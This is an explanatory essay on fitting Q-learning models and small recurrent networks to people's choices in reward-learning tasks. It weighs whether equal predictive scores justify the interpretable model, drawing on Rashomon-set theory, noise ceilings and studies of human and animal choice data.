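# Interpretable Models and Recurrent Neural Networks on Behavioural Data: When Equal Accuracy Justifies the Simpler Model

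## Predicting choices with a small model or a recurrent network

In psychology and neuroscience, researchers model behaviour computationally by writing equations that predict a person's or an animal's next choice from past experience, then fitting those equations to a record of real choices. The result is usually a cognitive model, a few equations whose parameters have a psychological meaning, such as how fast somebody learns from a reward. In recent years researchers have also fitted recurrent neural networks (RNNs) to the same records. An RNN carries a hidden state from one trial to the next and learns how to update it from the data rather than from a theory. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) notes that even very small RNNs can capture patterns in sequences of choices that conventional cognitive models miss.

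A small model often predicts the same choices as well as a recurrent network, or only slightly worse, and researchers keep it because a person can interpret its parts. Some researchers object that any lead the network has is a sign that the small model is missing something, while others would rather constrain the network until it is interpretable too. Much of the disagreement stems from how the two models work and how researchers score them.

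### Tasks with changing payoffs

Most of the comparisons use reward-learning tasks. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the basic version, known as a bandit task after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines, each of which pays 1 with its own probability and otherwise 0, and has to learn by trial and error which pays more often. In their example, two machines pay on 20% and 80% of plays, and the participant plays 1,000 times.

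When payoffs are fixed, there is little left to learn after the first few dozen plays, so experimenters often let them change. In reversal learning, the better and worse options swap without warning. One of the datasets Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* contains the choices of two monkeys whose options paid with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The swap came between trials 30 and 50 of an 80-trial block. In a drifting bandit, the payoffs change gradually. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, gave people four options worth 1 to 100 points. Each option's average payoff followed its own random walk, with a slight pull back towards 50, and individual payoffs varied around that average. Their final dataset has 617,871 valid trials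 from 862 people, in blocks of 150 trials. In the more elaborate two-stage task, each first choice usually leads to the same one of two further states but sometimes to the other, and the payoff depends on the state reached.

In all these tasks, each choice may depend on everything that came before it. No two trials share the same history, so researchers learn little by averaging over similar trials, as Wilson and Collins point out. Any model of such data needs some form of memory.

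### Q-learning

The standard cognitive model for these tasks is Q-learning. For each option it holds one number, the Q-value, which estimates the reward that the option brings. After a choice $a_t$ on trial $t$ and a reward $r_t$, the value of the chosen option changes by

$$Q_{t+1}(a_t) = Q_t(a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t - Q_t(a_t)\,]$$

and in the basic version the other values stay where they are. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between the reward that came and the reward that the value predicted. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the gap the update closes.

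A second equation, the softmax, turns the values into choice probabilities:

$$p_t(k) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_t(k))}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\, Q_t(i))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the model chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the highest-value option more reliably.

In an example with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 5$, two options both start at a value of 0.5. The participant picks the first option and receives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so the value of that option rises by 0.15 to 0.65, while the other stays at 0.5. With two options, the softmax depends only on the difference between the values, so the probability of repeating the choice is $1/(1+e^{-5 \times 0.15})$, or about 0.68. If the participant repeats it and gets no reward, the value falls to $0.65 - 0.3 \times 0.65 = 0.455$, just below that of the untried option, and the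 probability of a third choice in a row drops to about 0.44.

After many trials, the value of an option is a weighted sum of the rewards it has produced, plus a trace of its starting value that fades with each update. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the latest reward has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. The model keeps only one number from each option's past, so it must make the same prediction after two different histories if they lead to the same values.

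Most researchers use more than two parameters. Two common additions are forgetting, which lets the values of options drift back towards a starting point, and perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice whether or not it was rewarded. Eckstein and colleagues compared 48 variants of Q-learning on their data, and the best had six parameters: the learning rate, the inverse temperature, a forgetting rate, the value options drift towards when forgotten, a bonus or penalty for repeating a choice, and a constant offset in each update. Ji-An and colleagues fitted more than 30 cognitive models, some of them Bayesian, across their animal tasks. In reversal learning, for instance, a Bayesian model can track a single number, the probability that the first option is currently better, and update it by Bayes' rule after each outcome.

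### The gated recurrent unit

The network that Ji-An and colleagues fitted is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a common kind of RNN. Its state $h_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each unit. Its input $x_{t-1}$ describes the last trial: the choice, the state it led to (in tasks that have one), and the reward. The update has four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
g_t &= \sigma\big(A_1(x_{t-1}) + B_1(h_{t-1})\big)\\
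z_t &= \sigma\big(A_2(x_{t-1}) + B_2(h_{t-1})\big)\\
n_t &= \tanh\big(A_3(x_{t-1}) + g_t \odot B_3(h_{t-1})\big)\\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\odot n_t
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each $A$ and each $B$ takes the list in its brackets and returns, for every unit, a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, called a bias. The weights and biases are parameters that the network learns.

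The third line computes a candidate state $n_t$ from what just happened and the old state. The reset gate $g_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes the old state with the candidate. A unit keeps its old value where $z_t$ is close to 1 and takes the candidate value where $z_t$ is close to 0. A weighted sum of the units gives each option a score, and the same softmax as before turns the scores into probabilities.

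This looks a long way from Q-learning, but it is closer than it looks. Rearranging the last line gives

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\odot(n_t - h_{t-1})$$

which is the Q-learning update with $1 - z_t$ in place of the learning rate and $n_t$ in place of the reward. A unit that stands at 0.5, with an update gate of 0.7 and a candidate of 1, moves to 0.65, just as the Q-value did. (The tanh never quite reaches 1, but the weights that read out the state can make up for the scale.)

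Q-learning moves a value towards the reward at a constant rate, whereas in a GRU both the rate and the target depend on the last choice, the reward and the current value of every unit. So a reward can change a low value a lot and a high value hardly at all, and an outcome for one option can change the value of the other. The modeller doesn't have to specify these effects in advance. However, each unit can only move part of the way towards a target between −1 and 1, and Ji-An and colleagues accept that this may restrict what the smallest networks can do.

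Both models therefore fit one template:

$$\text{state}_t = f(\text{state}_{t-1},\ \text{last choice},\ \text{last reward}), \qquad p_t = \text{softmax}(\text{readout of state}_t)$$

In the cognitive model, a researcher chooses $f$ and leaves a few constants to be fitted, whereas in the network $f$ is flexible and learned from the data. A network should therefore be able to imitate a cognitive model. Ji-An and colleagues tested this by fitting small GRUs to choices simulated by artificial agents that followed Q-learning-type or Bayesian rules. The GRUs predicted those choices as well as the models that had generated them. The best network had as many units as the true model had changing quantities.

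The flexibility of recurrent networks requires more parameters. Ji-An and colleagues report 2 to 10 for their cognitive models and 40 to 80 for GRUs with one or two units. For example, a two-unit GRU with three inputs has 42 weights and biases in the first three lines of its equations. Four more weights convert the two units into scores for two options, for a total of 46. The count rises quickly with more units. Eckstein and colleagues tried hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 units, and a plain recurrent network with 32 units needs roughly 1,350 parameters on their four-option task.

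### What "differentiable" means

To fit either model, a researcher finds the parameters that give the recorded choices the highest probability. The usual loss to minimise is the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice, summed over trials. A model is differentiable if this loss changes smoothly with every parameter, which lets a computer calculate the slope and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. This method, called gradient descent, is the standard way to train neural networks, and it can also fit a small model that is differentiable.

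The worked trial can show how. The new value was $0.5 + 0.5\alpha$, so it rises by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$. If the participant then repeats the choice, the loss on that second choice has a slope of about −0.80 with respect to $\alpha$: raising the learning rate from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the loss from 0.387 to 0.379. On later trials the slope has to take account of the fact that $\alpha$ also shaped the earlier values. Differentiating the update rule gives

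$$\frac{dQ_{t+1}}{d\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{dQ_t}{d\alpha} + (r_t - Q_t)$$

for the chosen option. After the unrewarded second choice this comes to $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.65 = -0.30$. A higher learning rate would now mean a lower value, because the latest outcome was bad. The first term carries the influence of earlier trials forward, and software computes the same quantity for every parameter by working backwards through the sequence. For a GRU the procedure is identical, only with more terms.

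A differentiable interpretable model is a model with readable parts whose parameters a researcher fits by gradient descent. Eckstein and colleagues trained their Q-learning models with Adam, a form of gradient descent, and ran the same search over training settings that they ran for their networks. To keep the model's learning rate between 0 and 1, they used the gradient to adjust an unrestricted number and then passed that number through a squashing function.

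The same machinery allows regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting noise in the data. One way is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Eckstein and colleagues penalised squared weights in all their models, including Q-learning, while Ji-An and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the recurrent weights in their GRUs. Another way is to stop training once predictions on a separate set of trials no longer improve. A penalty can also make a model easier to interpret. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues trained a network by gradient descent with a penalty on every piece of information it carried from trial to trial. As a result, most of its internal channels stopped carrying information.

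For some cognitive models, the probability of the data is hard to compute. If choices depend on a hidden state, such as whether the participant was paying attention on each trial, the calculation may require a sum over every possible sequence of hidden states, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of trials. In *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, Rmus, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training RNNs on simulated data to take in a whole sequence of choices and return estimates of a cognitive model's parameters. Although these networks are often GRUs too, they are used to fit cognitive models, not to compete with them at predicting choices.

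### Three meanings of "simple"

When a paper reports that the simpler model did just as well, the meaning of that result depends on what "simpler" means. Most often it means having fewer parameters. Wilson and Collins recommend models "as simple as possible, but no simpler", arguing that such models are easier to fit and interpret and less likely to capture noise. Many traditional criteria for comparing models subtract a penalty for each parameter.

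To compare the simplicity of models, Ji-An and colleagues mainly count dynamical variables rather than parameters. Dynamical variables are the quantities a model updates on every trial, such as Q-values or the units of a GRU, whereas parameters stay fixed and govern the updating. Most cognitive models have few dynamical variables, typically under ten according to *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators* (2024). By this count, a Q-learning model with two Q-values and a GRU with two units are equally simple, although the Q-learning model has 2 parameters and the GRU has 46.

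A model with fewer parameters can have more dynamical variables. One of the cognitive models that Ji-An and colleagues fitted to the two-stage task treats the last outcome as a cue and learns separate action values for each cue. It has two parameters, a learning rate and an inverse temperature, but eight dynamical variables. Their one-unit GRU for reversal learning has one dynamical variable but 38 parameters, because it has a separate set of weights for each of the four combinations of choice and reward.

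Neither count directly measures readability. A model is interpretable in this sense if a person can say what each part does in psychological terms. The learning rate in Q-learning is easy to describe this way, and so is the best model that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) reports for a planning task. That model keeps an established account of learning and adds a tendency to switch after certain outcomes, which affects the choice but not the learned values. But even a small model can be hard to interpret. Wilson and Collins give the example of a negative learning rate, which may improve the fit but makes no sense as a way of learning.

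Conversely, the network of Miller and colleagues is meant to be readable, even though the update rule for each of its five variables has about a hundred weights and biases. The penalty reduces the number of variables in use and the number of inputs to each rule, so that an expert can plot each rule. They concede that whether the result counts as interpretable is "ultimately subjective". That seems right, and it makes readability the hardest of the three to compare. It is also what people usually have in mind when they prefer the small model.

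### Scoring the predictions

A flexible model can always fit its training data rather well, partly by fitting noise. Researchers therefore compare models on held-out trials, sessions or participants, though how they divide the data can favour one model or the other. Penalising each model for its number of parameters is a poor substitute here. Ji-An and colleagues reject the usual criteria based on such penalties partly because the effective number of parameters in a network is hard to determine.

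The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of held-out choices for which the model's most probable option was the one chosen. It is easy to grasp, but it ignores how probable the model took that option to be. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, uses the full probability:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t(a_t)$$

This is the same loss used in fitting, averaged over the $T$ held-out choices, and lower is better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of one half scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

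Suppose a participant picks the left option on 80% of trials, with no pattern in when the exceptions come. One model gives the left option a probability of 0.8 on every trial, another gives it 0.6. Both name the left option as the more likely every time, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Their NLLs are

$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.500 \quad\text{and}\quad -(0.8\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4) = 0.592$$

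The first model's probabilities are right and the second's are not, but their accuracy is the same. Accuracy also fails to detect overconfidence. A third model that gives the left option a probability of 0.99 also reaches 80% accuracy, but its NLL is 0.929, worse than guessing, because NLL heavily penalises each choice the model considered very unlikely.

| Probability given to the left option | Accuracy | NLL | Likelihood per trial | Pseudo-R² |
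|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.929 | 0.395 | −0.34 |

In basic Q-learning, changing the inverse temperature affects how far the most probable option leads but not which option it is, as long as the inverse temperature stays above zero. If two options have values of 0.65 and 0.5, an inverse temperature of 2.7 gives the better option a probability of 0.6, and one of 9.2 gives it 0.8. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could therefore get one of the model's two parameters badly wrong without noticing.

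If the exceptions in the example really are random, no model, however large, can have an expected score below 0.500 on these choices. Researchers call such a limit the noise ceiling.

The last two columns of the table express the NLL in other units. Likelihood per trial is $\exp(-\text{NLL})$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the choices actually made. Miller and colleagues call it normalised likelihood. It differs from accuracy, the percentage of choices predicted correctly. In the table, the model with the right probabilities has an accuracy of 80% and a likelihood per trial of 0.606. Eckstein and colleagues report a "predictive accuracy" of 68.3% for their recurrent network and 60.6% for their best Q-learning model, but their formula is the exponential of minus the average loss. Their figures are therefore likelihoods per trial and are not comparable with another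 study's percentage of correctly predicted choices.

McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how far a model improves on a null model, usually one that guesses:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{model}}}{\text{NLL}_{\text{null}}}$$

Pseudo-R² is 0 for guessing and 1 for a model that gives every actual choice a probability of 1. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reports both negative log-likelihood (NLL) and pseudo-R² for models of the Horizon Task, an experiment on exploration with two options. A baseline logistic regression has an NLL of 0.543 and a pseudo-R² of 0.217. A very small GRU has 0.477 and 0.312, and a larger one has 0.435 and 0.372. The very small GRU therefore improves on the baseline by 0.066 in NLL and 0.095 in pseudo-R², and it raises the likelihood per trial by about four percentage points, from 0.58 to 0.62. These three numbers describe the same gap, though readers may find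 one more impressive than another. Pseudo-R² also depends on the number of options, so an NLL of 0.500 gives a pseudo-R² of 0.28 with two options and 0.64 with four.

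## The case for choosing the simpler model when accuracy is equal

When a small model and a network predict held-out choices equally well, the small model is still easier to check, dispute and correct. A researcher who sees a negative learning rate knows that something has gone wrong, but can't detect a problem this way from any single weight in a GRU. A colleague who thinks that people forget the options they don't choose can find the equation that leaves those values unchanged and revise it. The network doesn't allow this kind of inspection and revision, so on this view choosing it makes the model harder to understand without improving its predictions.

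### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives perhaps the best-known version of this argument, though about courts and hospitals rather than psychology experiments. Rudin argues against the common proposal to keep a black box and explain it, usually by fitting a second, simpler model to its predictions. She says such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

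An explanation can match a model's predictions almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in these data. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) also say in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that after-the-fact explanations are often unfaithful, incomplete or misleading.

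The same confusion could easily arise with choice data. In a bandit task, people mostly choose the option that has been producing rewards, so past choices and past rewards are correlated. A Q-learning model fitted to a network's predictions might match them closely even if the network mainly tracked which option the person had been choosing. The objection doesn't apply to a GRU with one unit, which is small enough for a researcher to plot its exact update without fitting a second model.

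Rudin also argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for structured data with meaningful features. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules using only age, sex and the number of past offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms were at most 1% apart on a fixed dataset. Interpretability improved the predictions more, because reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, which could be corrected before fitting again. Rudin adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the power engineers could comment on a logistic regression, and that their comments helped to repair the dataset.

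Rudin suggests a rule that, for high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs as well. Estimating someone's learning rate doesn't carry such high stakes, so that argument doesn't apply to it. But psychologists build cognitive models to describe how someone decides, and a wrong account of how the model works defeats that purpose whatever the stakes. Rudin acknowledges that good interpretable models usually take more computation and expertise to build.

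### Why a large set of good models may contain a simple one

Why should an equally accurate simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer relies on the Rashomon set. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in 2001 for the common situation in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ and a tolerance $\theta$, the Rashomon set is

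$$R_\theta = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \theta \,\}$$

where $\hat f$ is the best model in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

The participant from the previous section picks the left option on a random 80% of trials. Among models that give the left option one fixed probability, the best assigns it 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.01 in NLL, the Rashomon set contains every model that assigns it a probability from about 0.74 to 0.85, so the ratio is about 11%.

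Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of a complex class. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 is enough to give a 99% probability that the best simple model scores within a known bound of the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

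Real simple models are not a random sample, so the second argument uses distance instead. It assumes that a good complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$, and that the loss is smooth, so that two models a distance $\delta$ apart differ in loss by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. If the complex model's loss is below the threshold by at least $K\delta$, the simple model is in the Rashomon set too. A larger Rashomon set can hold a greater number of complex models that are far apart, each with a different simple model nearby, so it contains more simple models.

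This argument depends mostly on the first supposition. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, a good simple model exists almost by assumption. But even a large Rashomon set can contain no simple models if they are all concentrated in one part of the larger class. Semenova and her co-authors accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. For choice data, the supposition means that some cognitive model comes close to whatever a good GRU has learned, which is what is in dispute. In the data of Eckstein and colleagues, the best of 48 Q-learning variants had an NLL about 0.12 above the network's, so with any smaller tolerance the Rashomon set would include none of the 48.

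The experiments in the 2019 paper are encouraging but coarse. Semenova and colleagues ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 public datasets, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees. Even the largest ratios were only around $10^{-37}$ per cent, but where the ratio was largest, the accuracies of all five algorithms were within about five percentage points of one another. The algorithms sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small too, so similar performance does not imply a large ratio. A researcher comparing models of choice may well care about differences of less than five points.

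### How noise enlarges the set

Simple and complex models seem to tie in accuracy especially often when outcomes are noisy. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*.

First, noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, so its error has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If noise flips 20% of the outcomes at random, the model is wrong on 26%, and the variance rises to 0.19. Over 100 cases, the standard error of its score grows from 3 to 4.4 percentage points. Second, when the loss is more variable, the score on the training data predicts the score on new data less reliably. Third, the analyst notices this gap in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models. Fourth, the simpler class contains a larger share of good models, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of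 good ones as a class becomes more complex.

The third step depends on what analysts do, which the authors simulated. As they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees. They also tested whether noise increases the number of good trees when the model class stays the same. Across 12 datasets, with up to a quarter of the labels flipped, that number rose on average with the noise. They describe the link as mostly experimental, without tight bounds to support it.

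Rudin generalises from this that sophisticated methods bring little improvement in noisy problems such as predicting who will reoffend, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, whereas large networks dominate in problems with almost no noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Whether choice data are noisy in this sense depends on how much variation remains unexplained once a model uses the person's entire history. The data look noisy, since people in a bandit task do not always pick the option they have seen pay best. But a choice that looks random under Q-learning may follow from a pattern five trials back, and nobody knows in advance how much of the apparent noise could be predicted from such patterns.

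### From tables to sequences of choices

These results mostly concern tables, in which each row is a separate case and each column already has a meaning. Most real tables seem to have a large Rashomon set, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), but it is easy to construct cases where the set is extremely small. Sequences of choices differ from tables in ways that matter for the theory.

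The theorems assume independent cases, but each trial depends on the trials before it. A researcher can restore independence by counting each person's whole sequence as one case, which would shrink the sample in Eckstein and colleagues' data from 617,871 trials to 862 people. One error term in the 2019 bounds is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)/2n}$ for a loss between 0 and 1, with $n$ cases and a failure probability of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the smaller sample would increase this term from 0.0016 to 0.042, or about four percentage points of accuracy.

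The noise experiments also used a different loss, which counted errors. Semenova and colleagues say it is unclear how their results extend to losses that also depend on how far off a prediction was. With such a loss, a single outlier could determine which models count as good. NLL has this weakness because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Noise does still enlarge the set of good models in the simple example above, but those models have one parameter and no memory. There, the same tolerance of 0.01 admits about 6% of the fixed-probability models if the participant picks left on 95% of trials, 11% at 80% and 14% at 60%.

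Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but differ internally. This shows that sequential problems can have many good models, but not that any of them is simple. The theory is therefore a good reason to look for a small model that predicts choice data as accurately as the network, but it is weak evidence that one exists.

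### What psychologists gain from a small model

Psychologists have reason to prefer a small model because they often want to compare people, and a learning rate has the same meaning for everyone. Someone with a rate of 0.6 relies more on the latest reward than someone with a rate of 0.3. The weights of GRUs fitted to two people don't correspond in this way. Renumbering a network's units doesn't change its predictions, so unit 1 in one person's network may have the same function as unit 2 in another's.

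The comparison only works if the data can be used to estimate the parameters precisely. In the earlier worked example, halving the learning rate to 0.15 and doubling the inverse temperature to 10 leaves the probability of repeating a rewarded first choice unchanged at 0.68. After an unrewarded second choice, the probabilities under the two settings differ only slightly, at 0.44 and 0.47. Distinguishing people with these settings therefore takes many trials, although a model with two parameters should still need fewer than a network with 46.

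A small model can also make predictions for a task that nobody has run yet. To move Q-learning from two options to four, a researcher adds two Q-values and keeps the same equations. A GRU trained on two options has no weights for a third. The Q-learning predictions may turn out wrong, but a failure would point to a particular assumption.

### Is parsimony a good guide?

So far "simple" has mostly meant readable. Many scientists also value parsimony for its own sake, a preference that Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) question in *Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?* They distinguish two kinds of parsimony that people often confuse. A model can be parsimonious because it is inflexible and fits few patterns of data, or because it has few meaningful components. They then ask whether either kind reliably provides what scientists want from a model.

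Simplifying assumptions improve predictive accuracy when they are right and reduce it when they are wrong. A large number of parameters does not always lead to overfitting, either. In one illustration, the data come from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as a cubic, because the fitting procedure favours smooth solutions. A defender of the small model can accept all of this, because when two models have the same held-out score, the researcher has already measured accuracy and doesn't need parsimony as a stand-in for it.

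Interpretability is a harder reason to defend, because a model with fewer parameters is not always easier to interpret. A nonlinear model with a single parameter can trace the outline of an elephant, but nobody could interpret that parameter. A model of working memory with thousands of neurons can be understood at the level of brain areas. These examples are evidence against measuring interpretability by the number of parameters, but they do not contradict Rudin, who treats interpretability as specific to each field and never equates it with size.

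Dubova and colleagues make a stronger argument that a model can be easy to understand but wrong about the world. They cite an analysis of LEGO prices in which sets for older children come out as more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number of pieces. A learning rate could be misleading in the same way if the model leaves out perseveration. An omission is still easier to spot and fix in a readable model, but only if somebody thinks of the missing variable.

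The evidence is mixed on whether simpler models are better guides for research. They are easier to reason with, but scientists who use them are tempted to keep reusing the narrow tasks that suit them. In a computer simulation by Dubova and others, scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with better models than those who let a misspecified model guide them. The problem there was misspecification rather than simplicity, and a network can be misspecified too. Still, equal accuracy on one bandit task provides little evidence about whether the small model would be a safe guide to the next experiment.

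Saving computation matters least in this debate. Small models usually take less computation to fit, except those whose likelihoods are hard to compute. At the scale of most choice experiments, neither small models nor recurrent networks are likely to strain the available computing resources.

Dubova and colleagues recommend using both kinds of model, often starting with the complex one. A researcher fits a flexible model to find the structure in the data, then compresses it into a small one, which can be more accurate than a small model fitted directly. Someone who favours simple models can accept this approach, because people still end up using the readable model.

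### When several simple models tie

The Rashomon set creates a more serious problem for the defender. By the distance argument, a large set contains several simple models, and they may disagree. Breiman used the Rashomon effect to make this point. As Rudin recounts, he imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks, but they give different pictures of how nature produced the data.

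*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of near-optimal models from how much they disagree in their predictions and in the inputs they rely on. Both kinds of disagreement matter for choice data. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 neural forecasting architectures on 11 datasets. Models with nearly equal loss often forecast quite different paths, sometimes with changes in opposite directions. An average score over trials could hide similar differences between models of choice.

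The models already described can easily produce the same prediction from different inputs. In Q-learning, the 0.68 probability in the worked example comes from the reward. A model with no learning, only a fixed bonus of 0.75 for repeating the last choice, gives the same figure. Their predictions differ after unrewarded choices, so if the chosen option is nearly always rewarded, the data contain little to distinguish them. Both models are small and readable, but only Q-learning implies that the person learned anything.

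Rudin sees having many good models as largely an advantage, because experts can pick the one they find easiest to interpret. That makes sense for a hospital that needs a reliable score, but less sense for a psychologist, who would be choosing a theory of learning by taste. Equal accuracy can justify preferring a readable model to a network, but it gives no reason to believe that model over another readable one with the same score. To choose between tied models, researchers need tests on which the models make different predictions.

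## The case for treating a recurrent network's lead as a sign of missing structure

The argument for the small model is simplest when the two scores are equal, but often the network predicts slightly better. On a second view of these comparisons, that lead matters a great deal. A flexible network can represent almost any way in which the next choice might depend on the past, so its held-out score estimates how much of the behaviour is predictable. A small model that predicts less well has therefore left something out. On this view, the gap of about 0.12 in NLL between Eckstein and colleagues' best Q-learning model and their network measures structure that Q-learning lacks.

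A small model's score can't show whether its remaining errors come from real randomness or a missing mechanism. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, point out that researchers who improve a model step by step therefore don't know when to stop, and propose the network's score as the standard to reach.

### Patterns that the baselines missed

Dezfouli and colleagues tested 101 people: 34 with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy controls. Participants pressed one of two buttons to win chocolates or crackers, in 12 blocks of 40 seconds, and made a little over 100 presses per block. One button delivered a snack on 25%, 12.5% or 8% of presses, depending on the block, and the other on 5% in every block.

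For each group, the researchers trained an LSTM, a kind of RNN similar to the GRU, and compared it with four baselines. Two were Q-learning models, one with perseveration and one without. A third, called generalised Q-learning, kept two values and two records of past choices for each button, all with their own learning rates, and had 12 parameters. The last was a logistic regression on the choices and rewards of the previous 18 trials. They scored each model on one participant at a time, after fitting it to everyone else in that person's group.

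The two ordinary Q-learning models could not reproduce one clear pattern in the data. In the healthy and depression groups, a reward made people about 11 percentage points *less* likely to press the same button again. No parameter values let ordinary Q-learning produce this drop, because in that model a reward always makes a repeat more likely. Generalised Q-learning and the logistic regression could both produce it, since they allow a recent reward to count against a button. A researcher who checked only such summaries might have stopped at these two models.

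The network still predicted better than the best baseline, logistic regression. Its NLL was lower by 0.069 in the healthy group, 0.107 in the depression group and 0.128 in the bipolar group, which means it gave the actual choices a probability 7% to 14% higher on average.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers fed it invented sequences of presses and rewards and recorded its predictions. They found that healthy people became slightly less likely to stay with a button the longer they had been pressing it, which none of the baselines captured. In the bipolar group, 45% of runs on one button lasted a single press, against 37% in the depression group and 17% among healthy participants. Patients' short runs tended to be followed by others of about the same length, so they switched back and forth at regular intervals. The network reproduced these oscillations when it generated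 its own choices on the task. The two better baselines could alternate on every press to some extent but failed to reproduce longer rhythms, and enlarging generalised Q-learning to 140 parameters didn't help.

The oscillations are visible in the raw choices, so the baselines did miss something, but it is less clear how much of the network's lead the oscillations explain. The researchers chose the network's size and length of training using the same participants on whom they tested it, though using the other two groups instead gave similar results. A bigger problem, which they acknowledge, is that a network can pick up individual differences from people's early choices and adjust its later predictions to match. Q-learning with one learning rate for the whole group cannot do this, so if some people learn faster than others, the network would have a lead even if every participant followed Q-learning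 exactly.

The missing patterns also made little difference when the researchers used the models to predict which group a participant belonged to. The network was correct 52% of the time, generalised Q-learning 50% and the logistic regression 46%, where chance was about 33%.

### Noise ceilings and completeness

A gap of 0.1 in NLL means little unless one knows how large the gap could have been. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, put this on a scale. They define the completeness of a theory as the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that the theory achieves:

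$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $E$ is the expected prediction error, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the error of the best possible rule that uses the same inputs. $E_{\text{best}}$ is the noise ceiling expressed as an error.

In one of their examples, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, which predicts a lottery's average payout, has a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, has an error of 67.38. That still looks large. But people disagree about the same lottery, so even the best single prediction for each lottery has an error of 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore

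$$\frac{103.81 - 67.38}{103.81 - 65.58} = \frac{36.43}{38.23} \approx 0.95$$

and almost nothing remains to be gained without new inputs, such as information about the person.

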